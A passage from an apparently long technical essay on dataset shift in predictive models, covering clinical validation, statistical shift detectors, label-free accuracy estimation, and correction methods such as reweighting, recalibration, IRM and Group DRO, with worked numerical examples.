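| Temporal validation | Developers train on earlier years and test on later ones from the same place | Shifts that have already happened there, such as new treatments or record software | Differences between places, and later changes |
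| External validation | Researchers test the finished model on data from another place | Differences in patients, scanners and record-keeping between the places tested | Conditions elsewhere, and faults that all the places share |
| Silent prospective running | The model makes predictions about current patients, but staff do not see them | Recent changes, and inputs that arrive late, incomplete or in a new format | How staff react to the predictions |
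| Randomised trial | Researchers assign patients or wards at random to care with or without the model | Changes in care that the model causes, and their effect on patients' health | Changes after the trial or outside its sites |

Some problems appear only under working conditions. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. Even a very large test on stored images would not have included the photographs it rejected.

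Silent running can reveal problems such as a broken data feed within a week, but a week is too short to detect a moderate loss of accuracy. Fosset and colleagues imagine a hospital that runs an updated sepsis model silently for seven days before switching it on. If 50 patients develop sepsis that week and the model identifies 40 of them, its estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%.

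The hip-fracture and pneumonia models show which faults the series of validation tests can and cannot detect. The hip-fracture model, which relied partly on the make of the scanner, would pass internal validation. It might also pass temporal validation if the hospital had kept its scanners. It would probably do worse at a hospital with different scanners, so external validation is well suited to detecting this kind of shortcut.

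The asthma pattern is much harder to catch. A model with this pattern would pass internal and temporal validation, as well as external validation at any hospital that sends asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. It would also pass a silent run, because staff who cannot see the predictions would keep treating asthmatics as before. Only a trial in which doctors acted on the model could expose the pattern. London could reply that nobody should run such a trial, because the records never supported that use of the model. This reply is sound, but it depends on reasoning about how the data arose, which test scores cannot replace.

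### Does the drug analogy hold?

If a randomised trial shows that a drug works, doctors give it to patients who were not in the trial, often without knowing the mechanism. London's analogy suggests that a model that succeeds in a trial should also work beyond it. Grote objects that trial results generalise less well for models than for drugs. When a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect elsewhere, although philosophers dispute how far this holds. A model's performance, however, can drop badly in another hospital in the same city.

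This difference probably exists because a drug acts on the body, and bodies in neighbouring hospitals are much alike, while a model uses records and images, which each hospital produces in its own way. A model also helps patients only if staff respond to it. A change in record software, which would not alter the effect of aspirin, caused a sudden drop in the performance of the intensive care model described earlier.

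Researchers can adjust a trial result for a new site by a method called transportability analysis, which Fosset and colleagues recommend. In its simplest form,

effect at the new site = Σ (effect in group z) × (share of group z at the new site).

Suppose a model's alerts cut the death rate by 2 percentage points on wards that are well staffed with nurses and by 0.5 points on wards that are poorly staffed. If 90% of the patients in the trial were on well-staffed wards, the average effect was 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85 points. At a hospital where 20% of patients are on well-staffed wards, the expected effect is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. The model still saves lives there, but fewer than half as many per patient as in the trial.

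The calculation fails if the researchers leave out a factor that changes the effect. Fosset and colleagues advise against the method when such factors are unmeasured or when the two populations overlap too little. Researchers would include staffing only if they understood that an alert helps when a nurse is free to answer it, so applying a trial result to new patients takes some knowledge of mechanism. Much of that knowledge is about how hospitals work, which people can learn without examining the model. But if the effect also depends on the make of the scanner, someone has to find that out by examining what the model uses or by testing it on several scanners.

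The analogy with drugs has another weakness. London notes that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, and that doctors then adjust treatment in ways that go beyond the evidence. They can do this because they know something about kidneys, pregnancy or old age. Doctors who receive a risk score from an opaque model have less knowledge to draw on when a patient is unusual.

Grote also finds Durán and Jongsma's account too vague to apply. They do not say how many successful uses make a good record, or how accurate a medical model must be. Under their formal definition, a reliable system need only be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that succeeds by luck, which Grote considers a very low bar. He does not claim that transparency guarantees good performance on new data, and he agrees that larger and more varied training sets could help. But medical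 datasets are often small, partly because privacy rules limit sharing, and they contain too many potential shortcuts for developers to remove all of them. He favours networks with some comprehensible parts, such as a mammography model that bases its conclusions on similar past cases, as radiologists do.

### Accurate models that do not help patients

Hatherley and colleagues object that accurate predictions need not lead to better health. Doctors have to interpret a prediction and decide what to do about it, and some will ignore a model they do not understand. Earlier studies found that experts are especially prone to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, and that people are more likely to do so when the algorithm seems opaque. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand might therefore save more lives. Hatherley and colleagues apply London's phrase to his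 own position, suggesting that favouring accurate black boxes could itself be a "lethal prejudice".

This is a good argument against choosing a model by its test score alone, but London does not recommend doing that. He asks for trials that compare a model with existing care and measure results that matter to patients. If doctors ignore an opaque model, its benefit in such a trial will be small. The same trial could include a comprehensible model to show which one helps more. Hatherley and colleagues do show that nobody can assume the answer beforehand, and they point out that there was little evidence at the time that even the most accurate medical systems benefited patients.

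Their point about rejection also fits the Microsoft experiment. If seeing how a model works makes people more willing to follow it, they will follow it more often whether it is right or wrong. Whether that helps patients depends on how often the model is wrong, which dataset shift can change.

### Trials that go out of date

The most recent challenge to London's position comes from Fosset and colleagues, who also want to judge models by testing. They argue in a 2026 review that a conventional randomised trial is a poor fit for a clinical model. A trial often takes years, during which the developers may update the model or the hospital may change. In 2016 an international group redefined sepsis, replacing criteria based on signs of inflammation with criteria based on organ failure. If a trial of a sepsis model had been under way at the time, the definition of its outcome would have changed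 partway through.

A deployed model can also distort the data used to train its replacement. If a sepsis model prompts early treatment and more high-risk patients survive, a model retrained on their records may predict low risk for similar patients. The asthma example shows the same pattern, but here the first model helped create it.

Fosset and colleagues conclude that testing has to continue for as long as a hospital uses a model. They recommend trials that can add new versions of a model while they run, followed by monitoring with performance limits agreed in advance. If performance drops below a limit for some group of patients, the hospital stops using the model for that group and investigates. Depending on the cause, it may recalibrate the model, run a new trial or withdraw the model until a trial shows that it helps again. They would let low-risk models with stable performance and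 good external validation go straight to monitoring.

None of this requires a model that people can understand, but it does require them to find out why performance fell. In the review's worked example, a sepsis model becomes badly calibrated for patients aged 70 and over. Investigators discover that a change in working practices has altered when the model receives its inputs, and engineers recalibrate the model. If the cause had been a new definition of sepsis, recalibration would not have been enough, and the framework would call for a full trial before the hospital used the model again.

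## Detecting shift and estimating its harm without labels

The monitoring that Fosset and colleagues recommend depends on outcomes, which often arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan, and that a fraud may go unnoticed until a customer reports it. The inputs are available immediately, so another group of researchers treats dataset shift as a statistical problem, asking whether the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones and, if not, how much accuracy the model is losing. Answering these questions doesn't require understanding the model, so the same methods apply to a short list of rules and to a large neural network.

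Ordinary software often reports an error when it receives the wrong kind of input, but a predictive model usually returns a prediction without warning. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) looks for ways to make such systems raise an alarm. It aims to detect a shift from as few cases as possible, then identify the unusual cases and determine whether the shift is harmful.

### How shift detectors work

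A detector compares a sample of past data, usually from the held-out test set, with a recent sample of deployment data. It calculates the p-value, which is the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much by chance. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, usually 5%, the detector raises an alarm.

The simplest detectors test each input separately. For a numerical input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

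Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of cases with a value of z or less. In the earlier example, 80% of patients in the past data and 30% of those on the new ward were under 65, so Z is at least 0.5. With a hundred patients in each sample, a gap that wide would almost never arise by chance.

A model with many inputs needs many tests, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would give a false alarm about 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so an alarm requires a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less but makes small shifts harder to detect.

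Separate tests miss changes in how inputs go together. Suppose that patients' ages and blood pressures each keep their usual spread, but high blood pressure now occurs mainly in the young. Neither test would raise an alarm. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing whole cases. It uses a measure of how similar two cases are, for which Rabanser and colleagues chose

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ).

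This equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a speed that depends on σ. Then

MMD² = (average κ between two old cases) + (average κ between two new cases) − 2 × (average κ between an old case and a new one).

If nothing has changed, an old case is on average as similar to a new case as to another old one, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample but 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To get a p-value, the analyst pools the samples, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large as the original. The method compares every case with every other, so it is slow for large samples.

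The analyst can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If there is no shift, the classifier can only guess, and with samples of equal size it will be right about half the time. If it gets 120 of 200 test cases right, that is good evidence of a shift, because guessing would give a result that far from 100 less than 1% of the time. The cases that the classifier most confidently labels as new may show what has changed.

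*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes tools that calculate a distance between the two samples instead of a p-value and flag a shift when the distance passes a fixed threshold. The user has to decide how large a distance matters.

A deployed model receives a steady stream of cases, and a slow change may be too small to notice in any one day's data. Running detectors add up small deviations over time. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, cite a 1954 paper by Page for the best-known one, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). In its basic form it keeps a running total

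S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k),

where x_t is today's value, μ is the usual value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose that a model usually flags 10% of patients, that the share rises to 13%, and that k is one percentage point. The total then grows by about two points a day, and if the alarm is set at ten points, it goes off after about five days. A lower setting would give an earlier alarm but also more false ones.

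### How well the detectors perform

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and moving the images, removing examples of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or all of the images, and the detectors received between 10 and 10,000 images. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

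| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Separate tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier that tells old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on 32 numbers from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |

The best method overall was to run a separate test on the deployed model's probability for each class, so any classifier that gives probabilities can double as a shift detector. Lipton and others had already shown that, under suitable conditions, a label shift must change the distribution of a model's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on the outputs also detected many other kinds of shift.

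However, many different inputs can produce the same output. A detector that monitors only the outputs will miss a change in a variable the model ignores, even if that variable has begun to affect the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues accept that shifts that such a detector misses are easy to construct, but they suspect these are rare unless someone is trying to evade the detector.

Detection rates also varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 97% of the strongest rotations and displacements but only 40% of the cases in which some or all images of the digit zero (or the corresponding class of photographs) had been removed. Removing these images is a simple label shift, like a disease becoming rarer. The method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

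*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of the experiment and obtained similar results, which differed from the originals by an average of three to five percentage points for each of three methods. It also reported results separately for the two collections. When an alteration changed both the images and the mix of classes, all three methods detected it every time in the digits but only about 60% of the time in the photographs. A detector's record on one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

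Later tools still depend on sample size. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on other collections. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then ran eight window-level detectors from two open-source libraries on batches of 16, 32 or 64 of the new images. One test flagged most batches of 16, while others needed far more images. But their measure counts only the shifted batches a detector flagged, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

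Judging images one at a time was harder. The best of the six methods tested on the same network separated familiar images from new ones with an AUROC of 0.77. To catch 95% of the new images, each method would have flagged at least 83% of the familiar ones by mistake.

### Harmless shifts and hidden ones

A detector can correctly report a shift in the data when the model is as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of a hundred objects, taken from one side, and tested it on photographs from the other side. The detectors found the shift, but the classifier was no less accurate. They also found a harmless shift, with a p-value below one in a billion, between MNIST's original training and test sets, which most researchers had assumed were alike. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open.

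With enough data, a test can detect even a tiny difference, so a very small p-value may only mean that the sample was large. Leest and colleagues cite studies of working engineers in which measures of change in the inputs correlated only weakly with losses of performance. An engineer who investigates every alarm will spend much of their time on changes that do not matter.

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking an expert for the true outcomes of the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. This worked in their experiments with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases. It is a sensible way to save effort, but it still needs some labels, and the model's accuracy on the most unusual cases may understate its accuracy on the rest.

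The opposite error, a harmful shift that raises no alarm, is more dangerous, and concept shift can cause it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which random errors corrupt the labels while the input distribution stays the same. The model's accuracy falls, but no test on the inputs can detect this, however large the sample.

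The new definition of sepsis in 2016 could have had this effect, since a patient might count as septic under one definition but not the other. A decision to send asthmatics with pneumonia home could have had it too, because the patients who arrived would have looked the same as before.

### Estimating accuracy by reweighting

Since detecting a shift does not show how much harm it does, researchers also try to estimate the model's current accuracy. If the shift is a covariate shift, they can reuse the labelled test cases and count each one according to how common such cases have become. The importance weight of an input x is

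w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

and the estimated accuracy is the average over the n test cases of w(x) × c(x), where c(x) is 1 if the model got the case right and 0 if it did not.

In the example of the two age groups, patients under 65 fell from 80% to 30% of the total, so their weight is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Older patients rose from 20% to 70%, so theirs is 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. In a test set of 1,000 patients, the model is right about 760 of the 800 younger patients and 150 of the 200 older ones. The weighted count of correct predictions is

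760 × 0.375 + 150 × 3.5 = 285 + 525 = 810,

which gives the 81% calculated earlier, without a single label from the new ward.

With many inputs, nobody can work out the weights by counting, but the classifier that tells old cases from new can supply them. In an equal mix of old and new cases, 70 of every 90 older patients come from the new ward. A good classifier therefore gives an older patient a 78% chance of being a new case, and the odds, 0.78/0.22 or about 3.5, are the importance weight.

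The method has practical limits even when P(Y|X) stays the same. If past data include nobody over 90, reweighting cannot estimate how the model performs on such patients. Large weights also make the estimate less certain. In the example, each older patient counts more than nine times as much as a younger one. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted cases give about as much information as 390 unweighted ones. Leest and colleagues cap each weight at 5. A cap makes the estimate less variable but biases it wherever the true weight is higher.

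When outcomes are missing, as they are for rejected loan applicants, the estimate must correct for past decisions as well as for the new mix of cases. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines the two corrections. On records from eICU, a database of intensive care patients, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that made only one correction. The method assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded inputs, so it could not correct for the effect of loan officers also turning down applicants who seemed nervous.

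### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another way to estimate accuracy is to average the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. A well-calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if that average drops from 90% to 80% on new data, its accuracy should have dropped too.

A model that is well calibrated on past data may become poorly calibrated after a shift. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on images altered by 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. As the distortion grew stronger, the classifiers became less accurate and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out past data. It gave well-calibrated predictions on undistorted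 images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion increased.

Ensembles performed best under strong distortion. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But when Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images that were not digits, most of the methods still produced confident predictions. High confidence on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right, though low confidence may still be a useful warning.

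*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence without assuming that the confidence is calibrated. The method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled past data to find a threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those data. If the model got 910 of 1,000 cases right, the threshold lies just below the 910th highest confidence score. ATC then applies the same threshold to deployment data. If 81% of the new cases are above it, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

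This corrects for overconfidence that stays constant, but not for overconfidence that appears only after the shift. Garg and colleagues found large errors when the new data contained kinds of cases missing from the training data.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) observe that networks are often overconfident and that an uneven mix of classes can make this worse. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore adjusts confidence separately for each class, and they report that it estimates performance more accurately than earlier methods.

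*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) does the reverse, using an estimate of a model's current accuracy to correct its confidence after a shift. The paper acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as the estimate. If the estimate comes from the model's confidence, the reasoning is circular without some outside assumption.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

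Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming something about the shift. The medical test from the first section shows why. In past data, 10% of people were ill, and the test raised an alarm for 12.5% of everyone. Suppose the alarm rate in a new clinic is 5.75%, nobody knows yet who is ill, and the alarm is the only input available.

An analyst who assumes label shift supposes that the test still detects 80% of the ill and clears 95% of the healthy, and concludes that 1% of people are now ill and 14% of alarms are correct. An analyst who assumes covariate shift supposes that people with a given test result are as likely to be ill as before, and concludes that nearly 6% of people are ill and 64% of alarms are still correct. Both conclusions fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so the clinic needs some true outcomes or some causal knowledge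 to choose between them. Label shift is the more natural assumption here because diseases cause test results, but the clinic has to know that from medicine rather than from the data.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of such estimators, shows how much the kind of shift matters. Yu and colleagues tested ten estimators on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared an estimator's ranking of the models with the true ranking. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They counted a correlation above 0.7 as effective.

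ATC scored 0.95 on artificially distorted CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.97 on NICO++, where mainly the background of the images changed. Nine of the ten estimators were effective on each. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changes in NICO++ are mostly covariate shift, which would explain why most estimators worked there. But ATC scored only 0.22 on Waterbirds, 0.39 on CelebA and 0.05 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert. No estimator was effective on CelebA, and only one was effective on each of the other two datasets.

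In these three datasets, a shortcut works for most cases but fails for a minority group. Yu and colleagues tested the estimators on the group where models did worst. In CelebA's training photographs, most of the blond people are women, so models learned to associate blond hair with women and labelled blond men as not blond with high confidence. An estimator based on confidence then gives the models a good score on blond men, even though they consistently mislabel this group.

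One estimator, COT, did even worse, with a correlation of −0.92. It compares the mix of labels that a model predicts on new data with the true mix in past data, and treats a large difference as a sign of low accuracy. COT probably ranked the models almost in reverse because a model that correctly labelled every blond man as blond would produce a mix very different from the past one, while a model that got most of them wrong would produce a similar mix.

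The same idea works better when the frequency of each label stays stable. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) used a related estimator with the training data's label frequencies as its reference. Most of the estimator's errors stayed below 0.1 even as the mix of predicted labels changed, while estimates from average confidence were more sensitive to that change.

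Yu and colleagues also tested groups formed by class alone, without a strong shortcut. The failures disappeared, and the correlations averaged between 0.64 and 0.79 over five estimators. This supports their view that shortcuts caused the failures, although the test used a different dataset, so other differences may have contributed. A hospital would also want to know how far off each estimate is, which their measure doesn't show, because an estimator can rank models perfectly and still overstate the accuracy of each one by twenty percentage points.

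These results matter for Freitas's argument because label-free estimates are least reliable for models that depend on patterns that will not last. Someone who knew that a model used a person's sex to predict hair colour would have reason to distrust its confidence in its predictions for blond men.

### When the records change and the people do not

A fault in the data can also make these estimates inaccurate. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel their subscriptions. In one scenario, more users really had become less active. In another, the software failed to match half of the users, chosen at random, to their listening records and entered their activity as zero. A third combined the two. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score for three methods.

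| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when behaviour had changed, because inactive users in the new data were as likely to cancel as inactive users in the old data. After the failed join, many users with zero recorded activity were still listening every day. Reweighting treated them as inactive and gave too much weight to past users who had stopped listening, so its estimate was worse than assuming no shift.

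Optimal transport, as used here, matches each new record to a past one and assumes that the outcome stayed the same while the recorded inputs changed. That assumption is reasonable after a failed join but wrong when users' behaviour changes, because less active users are more likely to cancel.

In both cases recorded activity fell, and the cause could not be determined from the input data alone. Leest and colleagues therefore use logs that record whether each join succeeded. They reproduce the fault on labelled past data by deleting the same share of records, reweight the result using inputs that the fault did not affect, and run the model on it. In their experiments, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates. But they introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had already identified them. To use the method, people need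 to know how the model's inputs are produced, but they don't need to understand the model itself.

### A few labels, or an early warning

A small number of new labels can replace most of these assumptions. Lamaakal and colleagues choose recent cases at random, obtain their true outcomes and calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. Suppose that a model gets 20 of 200 such cases wrong. A simple version of the calculation, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than

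10% + √(ln 20 / (2 × 200)) ≈ 18.7%.

Their own limit is designed to stay valid however often someone checks it. Because the cases are a random sample of current data, it holds under any kind of shift, including concept shift. It is less useful to a lender who must wait months for the outcomes, since the applicants may have changed again by then.

All these methods also need data collected after the shift begins, so a hospital could not use them to detect a problem with a new scanner before its first images arrived.

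*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) tested whether statistics collected during training could give an earlier warning. Monin trained small networks to separate low digits from high ones in images where a coloured pixel revealed the answer. A second model used measures such as each network's confidence and how fast its internal numbers were changing to predict whether a lasting gap in accuracy between images with and without the pixel was about to appear.

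It was right 74% of the time on new training runs of the same kind of network, where guessing would give 50%, but only 58% of the time on a different kind. Monin calls the result a proof of principle. He also used images without the pixel to define the gap and to choose which training runs to study. A developer who did not know the shortcut would not have such images.

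## Correcting a model for shift

The statistical approach offers remedies for a loss of accuracy as well as ways to detect it. These remedies either adapt a model to new data or train it so that it needs less adapting. Every remedy assumes that something stays the same between past data and deployment data, but remedies differ in what that is. If the assumption is wrong, the remedy can make the model worse.

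### Weighting the training data

Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss on past cases, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, but "plain training" will do. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed multiplying each case's loss by its importance weight, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

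Cases that have become more common then count for more. The method assumes covariate shift, with P(Y|X) unchanged.

Suppose 5% of patients under 65 and 25% of older patients have a disease, and a crude model can give only one risk for everybody. In past data, 80% of patients are under 65, so plain training gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. On the ward, where only 30% are under 65, the true rate is 19%, and weighted training gives that figure. A model that uses age would learn 5% and 25% with or without the weights. Weighting therefore helps mainly when a model is too simple to fit P(Y|X) everywhere and has to be more accurate for some patients than for others.

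*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, lists seven ways to estimate the weights. The naive way is to estimate p_new(x) and p_old(x) separately and divide one by the other. With many inputs both estimates are poor, and a small error in a tiny denominator produces a huge error in the ratio. The other methods try to avoid this. One takes the weights from the odds given by the classifier that tells old cases from new. Another, kernel mean matching, chooses the weights that make the old cases resemble the new ones as closely as possible on average, which in effect minimises the MMD between the two samples.

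A third method, KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure), builds w(x) from smooth bumps centred on new cases. It adjusts the heights of the bumps to make the average of log w(x) over new cases as large as possible, while keeping the average weight over old cases at 1. With only the two age groups, this means maximising

0.3 × log(w_young) + 0.7 × log(w_old), where 0.8 × w_young + 0.2 × w_old = 1.

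The solution is 0.375 and 3.5, the same weights as before.

Weighting increases variance, because 1,000 past cases with these weights are again equivalent to only about 390 unweighted ones. Most of the training signal now comes from 200 older patients, and the model can easily fit their chance details. A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With square roots, the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 750 unweighted ones, but the model then trains as if 43% of the new patients were older, when the true figure is 70%.

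### Correcting for a new mix of outcomes

When the frequency of the outcomes has changed, the weights depend on Y, which nobody has observed in the new data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to recover the weights from the model's mistakes. Their example is a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know how many are ill.

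The derivation takes two steps. Under label shift, ill patients look the same as before, so the model flags the same share of them, and likewise for healthy patients. The share of new patients that the model flags must therefore be

q(flag) = p(flag | ill) × q(ill) + p(flag | healthy) × q(healthy),

where p refers to past data and q to new data. The developers know both values of p from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each prediction for each true outcome. The clinic can count q(flag) without any labels. That leaves one unknown.

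The test catches 80% of the ill and clears 95% of the healthy. If it flags 42.5% of new patients, and π is the share of them who are ill, then 0.425 = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π), so π is 50%. If 10% were ill in past data, each ill case gets a weight of 0.50/0.10 = 5 and each healthy case a weight of 0.50/0.90 ≈ 0.56. With more than two outcomes, there is one equation for each possible prediction, and inverting the confusion matrix solves them together.

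Developers can use these weights to retrain the model, or they can correct its predictions directly. In past data, an alarm meant a 64% chance of illness, or odds of about 1.8:1. The odds of illness before any test have since risen ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Multiplying the odds after an alarm by nine gives about 16:1, or a 94% chance of illness.

Lipton and colleagues assume two things besides label shift. Every outcome in the new data must also occur in past data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible, which here means that the test flags ill and healthy people at different rates. Under these conditions, their method works even if the model is inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, but a weak model makes the estimate more sensitive to small errors. An error of one percentage point in the share of people flagged shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.3 points for the test above, and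 by 10 points for a test that flags 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy.

Epidemiologists had derived an estimator of this kind by 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, which steadies them when data are scarce. The other starts with a guess at the new prevalence, adjusts every patient's predicted probability to fit it, takes the average as the next guess and repeats. This second method treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so unlike the confusion matrix method, it relies on the model being calibrated.

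None of these methods can check its main assumption. If the winter also brings flu and the test now flags 20% of people without the disease, a flag rate of 42.5% means that 37.5% have the disease, but the calculation would still return 50%.

### Recalibrating and retraining

If recent labels are available, developers can use them directly. Recalibration leaves the model as it is and adjusts only the probabilities it reports, usually with a formula such as

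new log odds = a + b × old log odds,

where a and b come from recent cases. Suppose that 20% of the patients to whom the model gives a 10% risk now fall ill. If b is 1, recalibration multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 20% and one of 50% becomes 69%. Since there are only two numbers to estimate, a modest sample is often enough. But the patients stay in the same order as long as b is positive, so recalibration assumes that the model still ranks them well. It cannot repair a hip-fracture model that has begun to rank patients wrongly because the hospital bought a new scanner.

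Retraining can repair the ranking because it refits the whole model. It assumes only that future patients will resemble those in the new training data. That assumption can fail in two ways even when the labels are accurate.

One hazard of retraining is that outcomes can take time to appear. Suppose that 8% of a lender's loans default within two years, half of them in the first six months. If the lender retrains on six-month-old loans and counts every loan still running as a success, the new model will learn a default rate of 4%. If the lender waits two years for the full outcomes, the training data will come from people who applied two years ago.

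The other hazard, which Fosset and colleagues describe, is that the model has changed the outcomes. Suppose that 30% of a group of patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, that treatment prevents two-thirds of these cases, and that staff treat anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The first model correctly predicts 30%, the staff treat the group, and 10% develop sepsis. A model retrained on those records predicts 10%. The staff stop treating the group, sepsis returns to 30%, and the next retraining starts the cycle again. Each model is accurate about the records it learned from. To break the cycle, developers would have to record who received treatment and predict what would happen without it, which is a question about causes.

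### Looking for relations that stay the same

Retraining happens after a shift, but other methods are meant to prepare a model for future shifts. They compare past data from several settings, such as different hospitals or years, and rely on the assumption that a pattern that holds in all of them will hold in the next one.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in 2019. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, which the model had to classify as low or high. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape agreed with its label 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training setting, 80% in another and only 10% in the test setting. A model that relies on colour is right about 85% of the time in training but 10% in the test.

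IRM divides a model into a part φ that computes features and a part w that weighs them up, and it requires a single w to be the best choice in every setting at once. In log odds, the best weight for colour is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in one setting and log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 in the other, so no single weight is best in both. The best weight for shape is log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 everywhere. Only a model that ignores colour meets the requirement. In practice, developers turn the requirement into a penalty and minimise

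Σ over settings e of [Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ as w changes)²],

where Rₑ is the average loss in setting e. The slope is zero when w is already the best choice for that setting, and λ controls how much the penalty matters.

In worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), developers divide past data into groups and train the model to minimise the loss in whichever group currently has the highest. If the deployment data are a new mix of the same groups, the overall error is a weighted average of the groups' errors, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. A model that is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones will be wrong for at most 25% of patients on any ward, whatever its age mix. This guarantee assumes that the relation between input and outcome stays the same within each group, and that the developers have listed the right groups.

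Adarsh Subbaswamy, Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria's approach starts from human knowledge instead. People draw a diagram of what causes what and mark the mechanisms that may change, and an algorithm looks for a predictor that does not depend on them. In an example from *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022), a disease's effect on a patient is likely to stay the same, but a hospital's policy on prescribing a drug is not.

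The pneumonia data show why the distinction matters. The risk of death for an asthmatic patient is

P(death | asthma) = Σ over types of care t of P(death | asthma, t) × P(t | asthma).

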